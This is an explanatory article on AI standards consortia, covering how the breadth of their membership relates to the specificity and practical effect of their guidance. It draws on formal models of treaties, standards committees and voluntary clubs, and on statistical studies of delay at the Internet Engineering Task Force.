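# AI standards consortia: how the breadth of their membership affects whether their guidance has practical effect

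## What AI standards consortia are and how they write guidance

An AI standards consortium is a voluntary membership organisation that writes guidance, specifications or tests for artificial intelligence. It works outside the formal national and international standards bodies. Its members are usually companies, universities and civil-society groups, and sometimes government agencies. Its documents cover topics such as how to test a model before release or how to label synthetic video. Companies do not have to follow these documents unless a law or contract requires it.

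Some of these groups are large. *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 partners of the Partnership on AI, including Apple, OpenAI, the BBC, UNICEF and the American Civil Liberties Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened another group with nearly 300 members. People often claim that few companies act differently after such a group publishes guidance, because so varied a membership can agree only on vague wording. Others claim that guidance from a handful of companies would do worse, because outsiders would not trust it and most firms would not follow it. Testing either claim requires defining "broad", "specific" and "effective", since each can mean several things.

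### Consortia and their neighbours

The best-known formal standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, so votes belong to countries rather than companies. They run a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The IEEE, an engineers' association, also writes formal standards, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) noted that its participants are disproportionately American. A consortium can attach itself to an ISO/IEC committee as a liaison. Under ISO/IEC's 2026 procedural rules, the committee must treat a liaison's comments like those of a country, but the liaison has no vote.

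US policy distinguishes formal standards bodies from consortia by their procedures. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists five attributes of a "voluntary consensus standards body" in *Circular No. A-119, Revised*: openness, balance among interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Federal agencies must use standards from such bodies instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Most consortia lack some of the five attributes. Updegrove (2014), a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards groups, told OMB in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* that virtually all consortia charge a fee to take part, few have a formal appeals process, and they rarely require near-unanimity. He was arguing against a rule that would have put his clients at a disadvantage, so his praise for their speed should be discounted somewhat,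 but he had no motive to invent gaps in their procedures. The boundary is blurred because the criteria have no generally accepted definition even among formal bodies, as Contreras (2019) pointed out in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*.

Unlike a consortium, a trade association exists to represent one industry to governments and the public, though it may also write guidance. A self-regulatory organisation differs from a consortium in that it can discipline its members. The usual model is FINRA, the US body that oversees brokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as self-regulatory and modelled on FINRA, and *Google, OpenAI,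 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its reported name. In July 2026, analysts argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that whether such a body works will depend on design choices. A pledge is a text that companies sign once, with no standing organisation to revise the wording or check on the signatories.

### How a guidance document comes about

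A consortium begins with a few founders who provide money and agree on bylaws. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, six technology companies supported the organization with multi-year grants at its start. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in the latest annual report. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. Its main corporate funding is not earmarked, and directors approve the overall strategy but not the findings of a project. These rules make it hard for a donor to change what a project publishes, but they don't prevent a donor from leaving.

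The number of members in a consortium is a poor guide to how many of them make decisions, because members who pay different fees can have different powers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open specifications for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members as Enterprise and Government Adoption* (2026). Up to eight "platinum" members pay at least $350,000 each and get a guaranteed seat on its governing board. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free but have no vote, according to the price list in Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*.

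The next step is choosing a topic, and a member can block a text at this stage, before drafting begins. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* includes among its criteria whether partners will commit funding or effort to a line of work, and whether they might adopt the recommendations. Both are sensible tests for an organisation that wants results, but they also favour subjects that partners already like. ISO/IEC committees formally require two-thirds of the participating countries that vote to approve a new project, and at least four or five of them to supply experts.

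A working group then drafts the guidance. It usually consists of some staff and volunteers whose employers pay for their time, and people who attend every call have more influence on the wording than those who only read the result. OMB tells agencies to look at whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms and public-interest groups. Fees are not the only barrier, and even groups with a seat can have little influence. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017) surveys 45 international multi-stakeholder initiatives, mostly in farming, mining and consumer goods. It includes only initiatives that reserve places on their main governing body for at least two of four groups: industry, civil society, government and the communities that the business affects. It warns that civil-society representatives may lack the resources to prepare for meetings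 and attend them, may lack knowledge of the industry, and may come under pressure to conform.

Consortia put drafts out for comment, which takes time. A task force spent a year drafting Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*, which concerns how developers consult the people their products affect. The organisation then invited anyone to respond. In its *Public Comment* form, it asked how the text could be "more descriptive to enable users of this resource to take action", so the drafters knew that vagueness was a risk. Partnership on AI reported that the finished guidance took two years. An earlier project on documenting machine-learning systems also used open comment, along with a public forum and an expert steering committee. Partnership on AI's *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* traces this approach to the making of internet standards.

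Formal bodies follow a fixed timetable. At the default lengths, a standard that passes once through every ISO/IEC stage spends 38 weeks in ballots and consultations (12 for the proposal, 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry vote, 6 for the final vote), not counting writing and revision. Committees must respond to every comment. According to Updegrove, consortia first appeared in the early 1980s partly to escape this slowness.

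### Who can stop a text

Most standards groups decide by consensus, which generally means that a member with a real stake in the matter can block or delay a text by sustained objection, though unanimity is not required. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting views. The committee's leadership judges whether an objector counts as an important part of those interests. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed, because a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If consensus is still in doubt, a two-thirds vote can send the draft forward.

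At later stages, an ISO/IEC draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If thirty countries vote, all of them participating members, eight negative votes with technical reasons attached are enough to block the draft, even though 73% of the voters support it. A single country can rarely block a draft on its own.

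Consortia choose their own decision rules. Partnership on AI makes "independent determinations" that partners contribute to but none may dictate, so no partner has a formal veto. A partner can still argue for softer wording or tell the drafters what it would never adopt. Diluting guidance this way does not show up in a voting record and is harder to study than a veto.

An ISO/IEC committee that lacks the support for a full standard can still publish a "Technical Specification", which has lower standing but may become a standard later. ISO and IEC typically revise their documents every five years, Fort wrote, which is a long time in AI. Consortia can revise theirs as often as their members will pay for. They also tend to publish for free, while most ISO and IEC standards have to be bought.

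The last step, which many groups skip, is assurance, meaning any check that members follow the text, such as reporting, audit or certification. Of the 45 initiatives in the MSI Integrity survey, 41 evaluated their members' compliance and 35 could impose sanctions, but only 15 published evaluation results. These figures come from the initiatives' own websites, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had used the powers. The surveyed initiatives also set binding standards for their members, which is a stricter arrangement than an AI group offering recommendations.

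### Three meanings of breadth

People may call a consortium broad because it has many members, because its members have varied interests, or because it has wide coverage. A member's interests are how much it would gain or lose from different versions of the same text. Coverage is the share of firms whose conduct matters that belong to the group or follow its guidance.

A consortium's size, the variety of its members, and how much of the relevant conduct they account for can easily vary independently. Two hundred software vendors with the same business model would be a large group with little variety. A group of the four or five leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would be tiny and uniform but would cover much of the conduct that worries people about advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, comes close to this. Partnership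 on AI has many varied members, but its 2025 partner list leaves out Anthropic, though it includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The bodies that make decisions also need varied members. In 17 of the 43 initiatives for which MSI Integrity had the figures, one group outnumbered every other on the governing body by at least two to one. Under US accreditation practice, no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. AI consortia do health and safety work and also write technical specifications. Updegrove granted that such limits on seats may suit the first kind of work, but thought there was little point in having non-technical members in a consortium that does the second.

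### Specific, demanding, effective

Specificity is how precisely a text states who must do what, when or at what threshold, and what evidence would show that it was done. Stringency is how far the text's provisions go beyond what members already do. For specificity, the drafting rules of the formal bodies ISO and IEC, in the text that Metanorma hosts, allow only objectively verifiable requirements and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They have no rule on stringency, so a committee could write a verifiable standard that every member already meets.

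Four questions make a workable test of specificity. Here they are applied to two invented sentences.

*Vague:* "Organisations should take appropriate steps to assess advanced AI systems for serious risks before deployment."

A checkable requirement might read, "A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations shall have an outside laboratory run the consortium's hacking test on the model at least 30 days before public release, and shall publish the laboratory's signed score sheet."

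| Question | Vague sentence | Checkable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "Organisations", which could be the developer, the customer or both | The company that trains the model |
| What must they do? | "Appropriate steps", which each reader can define | Have an outside laboratory run a named test |
| When, or at what threshold? | Before deployment, but for "advanced" systems of no stated size | Above 10^26 operations, 30 days before public release |
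| What evidence would show it? | None | The signed score sheet |

The checkable sentence answers all four questions but is still not very demanding. It sets no passing score, so a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. If every large developer already ran the test, the sentence would not change what they do.

A low score on the test may reflect the subject rather than the membership, because sometimes nobody knows how to measure what the guidance covers. Fort noted that NIST's plan for AI standards listed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the topics that still need basic scientific work. Any committee, whatever its membership, would struggle to write a verifiable requirement for interpretability, so a fair comparison between broad and narrow groups has to use guidance on roughly the same subject.

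Practical effect is a ladder with four steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **A company adopts the guidance.** A signature or a company policy that cites the document is enough to show this.
2. **The company follows it.** This takes an audit, internal records or observation from outside, and a text specific enough that an auditor could find a breach.
3. **Its conduct changes because of the guidance.** Here the evidence has to include what the company would have done otherwise, for instance from similar firms that did not join, measured before and after. The main trap is the selection effect: careful companies may join because they are careful, and would have behaved well without the document.
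4. **Harm falls.** This needs counts of accidents, injuries or misuse, with the same kind of comparison. For rare catastrophes the count may be zero with or without the guidance.

Partnership on AI lists changes in its partners' practice as an intended outcome and plans to report progress through case studies. A good case study can establish the second step, but it is weak evidence for the third because partners with no progress to report are unlikely to volunteer.

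### The two claims

The argument against broad membership is that it makes guidance vaguer and slower to produce. Precise wording burdens some members, and the more varied the membership, the more likely it is that someone will object and that only general wording will survive. More members also means more comments and longer drafting, so the text may be out of date by the time it is published. Fort describes a similar trade-off in her comparison of three possible groupings of countries for AI safety standards. She rated a small set of like-minded governments high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group the reverse. The ratings are her own judgement, and they concern countries rather than companies and charities.

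Defenders of broad membership argue that companies writing their own rules have an interest in easy ones, and that outsiders know this. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, drew on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A small group may also miss hazards that only affected people would notice, and 6 of the 44 initiatives in the MSI Integrity survey gave such people a place on the main governing body. Firms that did not help write the guidance may see no reason to follow it, however precise it is.

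The first claim is mainly about the wording of guidance and the second mainly about who accepts it, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the first is right, consortia whose members have more varied interests should produce texts that answer fewer of the four questions than narrower consortia's texts on the same subjects. If the second is right, a narrow consortium could answer all four and still change nothing outside its own membership.

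## Formal models of how membership affects a standard

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of groups that must agree on a common rule. The models cover pollution treaties, technical standards and corporate reputations, so their results don't automatically apply to AI guidance. They are still useful because a modeler has to state every assumption, and the dispute over broad membership depends on assumptions that people rarely state.

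### One standard for five firms

Suppose five AI developers, A to E, are negotiating a safety standard whose stringency ranges from 0 to 10. The highest level each would accept is 9 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C, 4 for D and 2 for E. Firms that sign do exactly what the standard requires, and the others take no precautions.

If a single standard must cover all five firms and each must consent, the standard will be 2, because E will accept nothing higher. The five firms' precautions then total 10. If only A, B and C form a club, they can agree on 7, for a total of 21 even though D and E do nothing. A club of two or four produces a lower total than the club of three.

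| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Least careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all five | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Club of A to D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Club of A to C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Club of A and B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Each firm commits to its own level | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 2 |

This is the argument against broad membership in its simplest form, and it depends on adding the firms' precautions together. Suppose instead that the harm depends on the least careful firm, as it would if thieves could do the same damage with any developer's model and targeted the one that was easiest to steal. The broad standard now yields 2 and the club yields 0, because the firms outside the club do nothing. The ranking reverses even though the firms' preferences are the same as before.

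The better column to use depends on the hazard. For labels on synthetic video, it is the total, because each firm that adds labels reduces the amount of unlabelled video. For theft of a dangerous model, it is the last column, but only firms that have such a model should count. If D and E can't build one, the club scores 7. So a narrow club can do well on either measure if it has high coverage.

The table also shows levels of precaution rather than changes in them, so a universal standard of 2 has no effect if all five firms were already at that level or above.

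### Starting small and admitting others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) used reasoning of this kind to argue that international agreements become more demanding if they start with a few willing countries and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates their model with eleven countries that pollute the same body of water. Country 1 wants to pollute least and country 11 most. The members choose one pollution level for everybody by majority vote, so the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, the treaty sets the level that country 6 prefers. If only the five cleanest join, it sets the much lower level that country 3 prefers.

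In the five-firm example, A, B and C would begin at 7. D stays out until something raises its limit, such as customers who insist on compliance. If D comes to accept 7, the total rises to 28, and if E follows, it reaches 35, more than in any row of the table. If all five had begun together at 2, every increase would have needed E's consent. The order matters because a consent rule protects the level already in force, so latecomers cannot lower the standard from 7 unless A, B and C agree. But the total rises only if D and E come to accept 7. While both stay out, the total remains at 21 and the least careful firm remains at 0.

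The example simplifies Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's voting model, which assumes a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, four of the five firms could set a standard of 4 against E's wishes. The example requires consent instead because firms can leave a consortium. Gilligan makes the same objection about countries, which can refuse to sign if they lose the vote. The voting model also gives each country a favourite level rather than a limit, with the odd result that the cleanest members could pollute more than before and still comply.

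Starting small is not the best strategy in every model. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares agreements over time for a shared benefit such as slowing climate change. In that model, broad agreements are shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones but produce higher welfare, and a loose agreement that begins with few members can also grow large.

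### Letting members commit to different levels

The broad standard in the example is weak because all five firms must commit to the same level. Without that requirement, A can commit to 9, B to 8, C to 7, D to 4 and E to 2, for a total of 30. E's reluctance gives A no reason to do less, and a lower commitment from A would not make the deal more attractive to E. Gilligan showed that the supposed trade-off between broad and deep agreements follows from assuming that every member commits to the same level.

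His own model is a bargaining game over pollution. Each country has a preferred level for its own emissions and would like everyone else's to be zero, so each will trade some cuts of its own for cuts by others. One country is chosen at random to propose a treaty, which lists the countries invited and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited country refuses, there is no treaty that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is in force, members punish cheating by returning to their old emissions for a fixed period. The proposer therefore offers each country just enough to make it sign and comply.

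Gilligan works through a case with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and a more reluctant country would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to 2.18. The reluctant country still emits 1.34, the proposer emits 0.51, and the other three emit 0.11 each. If the four leave the reluctant country out, the total is 3.47. It is higher partly because the excluded country emits 2, but also because the four members' own emissions rise from 0.84 to 1.47. They gain less from the smaller treaty, so they agree to smaller cuts. In the larger treaty, the proposer can offer the reluctant country's cuts in exchange for deeper cuts by the rest.

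The five-firm example can't produce a result this strong, because its firms' limits are fixed. In Gilligan's model, what a country will accept depends on what the others offer, so a broader agreement can lead each member to do more.

The result also depends on the unanimity rule, as Gilligan acknowledges. The reluctant country would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for that round. A consortium usually can't put the same pressure on a reluctant firm, because if E leaves, the others will probably publish anyway and E will lose little.

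Separate commitments also require more negotiation. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare one uniform agreement with a set of tailored ones. A uniform agreement needs only one negotiation, but it must offer every member the inducement required by the member hardest to win over, so most members get more than they needed to join. Tailored agreements avoid this excess but require many more negotiations. A hundred countries dealing in pairs would need 4,950. When both the excess inducements and the burden of negotiating are large, their model favours a shallow common text for most members, special terms for some that need larger inducements, and exclusion of those that need the largest.

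A simpler compromise is to write one text with several tiers. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) gives the example of LEED, a green-building programme that awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings. A two-tier standard for the five firms would put A, B and C in an upper tier at level 7 and D and E in a lower tier at level 2. The total would be 25, compared with 30 for five separate commitments, and the least careful firm would still be at 2.

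Vague wording can be an informal way of setting different levels for different members. If all five firms sign a promise to take "appropriate steps", A can read it as 9 and E as 2. On paper this looks as good as five separate commitments, but nobody has recorded the numbers, so if E does nothing, no auditor can show a breach. A broad group that cannot agree on one level could instead write a specific text that states different levels for different members, though vague wording is easier.

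Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can be real when the purpose of an agreement is to coordinate on a single policy. His example is European monetary union, in which all members share one money supply and some governments discussed going ahead without the rest. A file format for marking AI-generated images is similar, because it is useless if it differs from firm to firm. Most safety precautions don't need to be uniform, since two developers can test their models to different depths without making either one's tests worthless.

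### When a committee takes too long

Membership may also affect how long it takes to agree on a text. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models a committee that must choose one technical standard from rival proposals. It has *k* + 1 members, each sponsoring one proposal, so there will be one winner and *k* losers. In every round, each member pays a cost to take part and randomly draws a new version of its proposal, keeping the old one if it was better. The member with the best proposal then makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which can include concessions such as cheap licences for its patents. The standard passes only if everyone accepts. Otherwise, the committee goes on to another round.

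How well this works depends on two quantities. Omega (ω) is the private gain from winning. For instance, a firm whose own technology becomes the standard avoids redesigning its products and may collect royalties. Gamma (γ) is the efficacy of concessions. If γ is 1, each loser gains as much as the winner gives up for it, and if γ is 0, the loser gains nothing.

Some delay is worthwhile in this model because proposals improve. The committee accepts the first proposal whose quality passes a cut-off, and delay is excessive when that cut-off is higher than the members' joint interest requires. Simcoe proved that delay is excessive only if ω is above 0 and γ is below 1.

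A committee of two shows why. Suppose the best proposal on the table is worth 16 to the two members combined. Another round would be worth 7.8 to each, since either might win it, for a combined 15.6. They are therefore jointly better off stopping now.

- If winning brings no private gain, each member gets 8 by stopping, and both vote yes.
- If the winner gets 10 and the loser 6, the loser will insist on another round unless a concession adds at least 1.8. The winner can give up as much as 2.2 before it too would rather wait. If concessions arrive at full value, there is a deal.
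- If concessions lose half their value on the way, the winner would have to give up 3.6. It refuses, and the committee goes another round at a cost to both members.

The full model derives the value of another round instead of assuming it, but the logic is the same.

Concessions lose value for several reasons. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly out of fear of antitrust law, and a technical compromise may make the design worse. If legal limits on payment are the obstacle, the committee is slow but holds out for a better proposal. Simcoe notes that if the concessions spoil the design, the link between conflict and quality could be quite weak. In safety guidance, the easiest concession is to soften a sentence, for example by adding an exemption or the words "where feasible". This does the drafters little harm and mostly hurts people who have no seat on the committee. Simcoe's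 model has no variable for vagueness and leaves those people out, so it explains why standards are slow better than why they are weak.

In the model, adding members can increase or reduce delay, but as *k* becomes large the cut-off approaches the best level for the group. A member's incentive to hold out depends on its chance of winning, which is one in *k* + 1. Few members of a committee of fifty therefore have much reason to hold out. Simcoe observes that in practice large committees often divide into a few coalitions of similar strength, and the effect then depends on the number of coalitions. In either case, conflict over who gains causes the excessive delay, rather than the number of members. Simcoe then tested the predictions about ω and γ on records of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards.

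For AI, ω would be large for a developer whose in-house test might become the test everyone uses, and small for a university. But the model also assumes that all members agree on which proposal is better and differ only over who profits from it. A company and a civil-liberties group may disagree about what "better" means. A concession can win over an objector who would lose money, but there may be no concession that would satisfy one who thinks the text is wrong.

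### Breaking a deadlock

When members can neither pay each other nor compromise, they can only wait for someone to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled one between two sponsors, each of whom privately knows the quality of its own proposal. Both benefit from a better standard, but the winner gets a larger share of the benefit than the loser. They measure vested interest, *v*, as the difference between the two shares divided by the loser's share, so *v* is 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser and 3 if it gets four times as much.

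A sponsor with a better proposal holds out longer, because winning is worth more to it, while the value of conceding doesn't depend on the quality of its own proposal. The better proposal therefore wins, after a delay proportional to *v*. This delay is most wasteful when both proposals are good, because both sponsors hold out for a long time and the choice between the proposals hardly matters.

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better. This person lets the sponsors argue for a while, so that the sponsor of a poor proposal has time to withdraw it, and then picks one at random if both remain. The next table applies their formulas, assuming that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The entries are the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced to account for delay.

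| How the committee decides | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Argue until one side concedes | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Argue, then a neutral participant picks | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Best proposal with no delay (an unreachable ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With moderate vested interest, arguing to the end is slightly better than tossing a coin. With strong vested interest it is clearly worse, because the delay loses more value than the better choice adds. The neutral participant does better than either method and steps in early, after delay has used up about 11% of the value when vested interest is moderate and 6% when it is strong.

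A more varied membership can therefore speed up a committee, contrary to the usual complaint that it slows decisions down. This requires that the neutral member's vote be able to settle the matter, which is impossible under strict unanimity or in arrangements like the Agentic AI Foundation's, where universities and non-profits join without a vote. The member must also be truly neutral, and Farrell and Simcoe warn that users and consumer groups may have interests of their own. They also would not automatically pass any proposal with two votes, because rival proposals usually have coalitions of unequal size behind them and the larger side could exploit the rule.

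### Why a company might choose a strict judge

A finished standard achieves little if its intended users don't trust it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, modelled a sponsor that needs to convince users and can choose which certifier judges its proposal. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's profit relative to the users' benefit. A certifier that gives more weight to users is less likely to approve the proposal, but users are more likely to act on its approval.

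Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) summarize the model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. Users' benefit from a standard is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the standard's publicly known strength, *b* is a hidden quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is whatever the sponsor concedes to users. Users adopt the standard if they expect the sum to be at least zero.

Suppose the hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the standard has known drawbacks that reduce its value to users by 6. Without a certifier, users expect a loss of 1 and don't adopt the standard. A certifier that approves everything above 1 is too lenient to change this, because the standards it approves have an average quality of only 5.5. One that approves everything above 2 is just strict enough, since the average rises to 6 and users expect to break even. The sponsor will choose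 that certifier, which gives it an 80% chance of approval, and has no reason to seek a stricter one.

If the known drawbacks are worth 8, the sponsor needs a certifier that rejects everything below 6, and its chance of approval falls to 40%. If it made a concession worth 1 to users, it could use a certifier with a cut-off of 4, which would raise its chance to 60%. In general, the weaker a proposal looks, the stricter the certifier its sponsor chooses and the more the sponsor concedes. Data that Chiao and colleagues collected on nearly 60 standards bodies largely fit the predictions.

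In the model, companies have a selfish reason to want critics involved. A developer whose promises the public distrusts gains more from a demanding group than a trusted developer does. But users respond to approval because the certifier could have refused it, so civil-society seats add credibility in the model only if their holders can withhold approval or at least dissent in public. A company that can choose its forum will choose one that is just credible enough to persuade users.

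The model is too optimistic because it assumes that users know exactly how strict each certifier is. The public does not know this about AI consortia, and a long list of respected members may make a lenient consortium look strict. A company could then get the benefit of a strict certifier's approval without the risk of being turned down.

### Reputation as a reward for joining

None of this explains why a firm would take on costly obligations. Potoski and Prakash answer this by treating voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members accept obligations beyond what the law requires, and in return they can use the programme's good name. Only members can use it, and one member's use doesn't diminish it for the others. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one example.

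The arrangement is fragile because outsiders see the label but not the conduct behind it. In the five-firm example, suppose customers reward each holder of a safety label according to the average level of precautions among all holders. A, B and C each take precautions at level 7, which cost 5 and earn a reward of 7, so each firm is 2 better off. If E then adopts the label without taking any precautions, the average falls to 5.25 and the careful firms are only 0.25 better off. If D does the same, the average falls to 4.2, which is less than the precautions cost, and A, B and C would do better to leave.

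This supports the case for keeping weak members out, but a small club of willing firms has the same problem. Before D and E arrived, C could have stopped working and still collected 4.67, the average of 7, 7 and 0, instead of the 2 it makes by being honest. Each of the three firms faces this temptation, however strict a standard it said it would accept. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies (outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions), but all of them cost money, so each programme has to judge how much checking it needs. C would earn nothing by cheating if an audit led to it losing the label.

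Strict requirements attract fewer firms, but each firm that joins helps to make the label known, so a larger membership can raise its value to everyone. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash) treats the tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in every club, and examines how programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency manage it. *Green clubs* (van't Veld and Kotchen, 2011) formally models a related tension between crowding, where extra members reduce the benefit to existing ones, and free riding by firms that leave the effort to others.

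Very broad membership can also weaken the reputational incentive to join. Potoski and Prakash point out that if every firm belongs, membership does little to identify the leaders. This is a problem for hazards that depend on the least careful firm, where the goal is universal membership. Reputation can attract firms that want to stand out, but it is a poor way to recruit the last firm, especially if that firm's customers don't care about safety.

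A programme also has to keep people's trust over time. Outsiders may fear that it will quietly weaken its rules once it has a good name, and Potoski and Prakash think they will be especially suspicious of programmes run by trade associations. Firms worry that the rules will tighten after they have spent money complying. Giving civil-society groups a say over revisions would ease outsiders' fear but probably make firms more worried.

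### Compatibility standards and safety guidance

Simcoe's model ends when the committee agrees, because a compatibility standard needs no enforcement. A company whose software cannot exchange data with anyone else's soon loses customers. Simcoe contrasts this with agreements over shared resources that people can deplete, which need monitoring and enforcement after they are signed. Most safety guidance is closer to these agreements, because a developer that skips a month of testing ships its product earlier, while much of the added risk falls on other people. Even a committee that worked perfectly could therefore produce guidance that its members adopt and then ignore.

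Gilligan's model covers what happens after members sign, but its method of enforcement is hard to apply to AI. Members punish a cheat by going back to their old behaviour, which Gilligan notes also punishes the other members. AI developers would have to respond to one firm's carelessness by becoming less careful themselves, which would put the public at risk. Members must also be able to tell when someone has cheated, and they cannot do this if the text is vague. Specificity therefore matters even among well-meaning firms, because a firm that would keep to level 7 if its rivals did needs a way to know whether they do.

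Some AI guidance resembles a compatibility standard. Developers gain from using the same format to mark synthetic images, or the same form to report incidents, much as they gain from using the same network protocol. Here they need a single standard and enforcement matters less, so the main danger is that rival sponsors will insist on their own versions. With guidance on how much testing to do, or when to delay a release, members can commit to different levels, and the main difficulty is getting them to keep their commitments. A consortium's success in getting the industry to adopt a file format is therefore little evidence that it could persuade a member to delay a release.

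## Statistical studies of standards bodies, treaties and labels

Simcoe tested his model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which suits the purpose because anyone can take part and its archives are public. According to Simcoe's earlier chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006), 21 people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. The share of participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

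The chapter was a preliminary study of how the size, scope and composition of IETF committees related to how long they took to agree, and it documented a marked slowdown as the internet became commercial. The IETF grew and commercialised at the same time, so the trend alone can't show which change was responsible. Simcoe's later study compared individual committees and documents to narrow down the cause.

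### Commercial interests and delay on internet standards

An IETF committee, called a working group, approves a draft when its chair judges that well over 51% of active participants support it. Under this rule, known as "rough consensus", no member has a veto. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The 1,053 that became standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to last.

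He wanted to know how much of that time came from distributional conflict, disagreement that arises because different versions of a standard benefit different members. Nobody records this directly, so as a proxy he used what he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on the working group's mailing list in the year before each draft that belonged to .com or .net organisations. When many companies join a group, the technology is probably close to being sold, and those whose version is rejected will have to redesign something. For instance, a group working on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two were competing for that market.

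Delay may also rise with the private-sector share because companies are drawn to difficult technologies, which take longer whoever takes part. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the experiments and implementation advice that the IETF publishes without endorsing. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so participants have little reason to delay them. A slow chair or a hard technical problem should delay both kinds of document. Simcoe therefore measured how much more steeply delay rose with the private-sector share for standards than for unendorsed documents.

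Each percentage-point increase in the share added an estimated 7.8 days to a typical standard. The share rose by 30 points over the period, so commercialisation added about eight months. Other methods in his June 2010 draft give considerably different estimates of the effect's size.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Implied delay from a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standards compared with unendorsed documents | 7.8 | About 8 months |
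| The same, using only differences within each working group | 5.4 | About 5 months |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | About 4 months |
| Adjusted for drafts that switched from one kind to the other | 12.3 | About 12 months |

Part of the 7.8 days comes from the unendorsed documents, which sped up by 3.3 days for each point of private-sector share. The eight-month figure assumes that standards would have sped up by the same amount without conflict over them. For readers who doubt this, the four months in the third row is the better estimate. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. When Simcoe published the study in 2012, he again linked the slowdown to distributional conflict.

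The last row adjusts for authors who give up on endorsement when a draft meets resistance and publish it as an unendorsed document. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a prospective standard before it came out labelled "Informational". Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in each first draft to estimate which kind of document its authors had intended. The resulting figure of 12.3 days is imprecise. The switching is the closest thing in the data to dilution, because the text is still published but nobody is obliged to follow it. Simcoe did not measure whether the wording of the standards that did pass became vaguer.

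His measure is also an imperfect measure of breadth. A working group that is 95% corporate is less varied, in the multi-stakeholder sense, than one that is 60% corporate, yet it took longer to agree. It had more members with a financial stake in the outcome, which fits his model, in which private gains from winning cause the excess delay. Adding academics to a committee wouldn't necessarily speed it up, since the standard would be just as valuable to the companies.

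University and non-profit participants could slow a standard down when they proposed it. With at least one such author, the gap between standards and unendorsed documents was about 156 days wider, and Simcoe put the general range at three to six months. He suggested that these authors had little to trade for support, such as a patent licence or a favour on another committee, because they usually worked on only one or two standards. The evidence is weaker than for the corporate share. Within individual working groups, the extra delay fell to 92 days, which could be due to chance, although it was 185 days for university authors alone, which is probably not due to chance.

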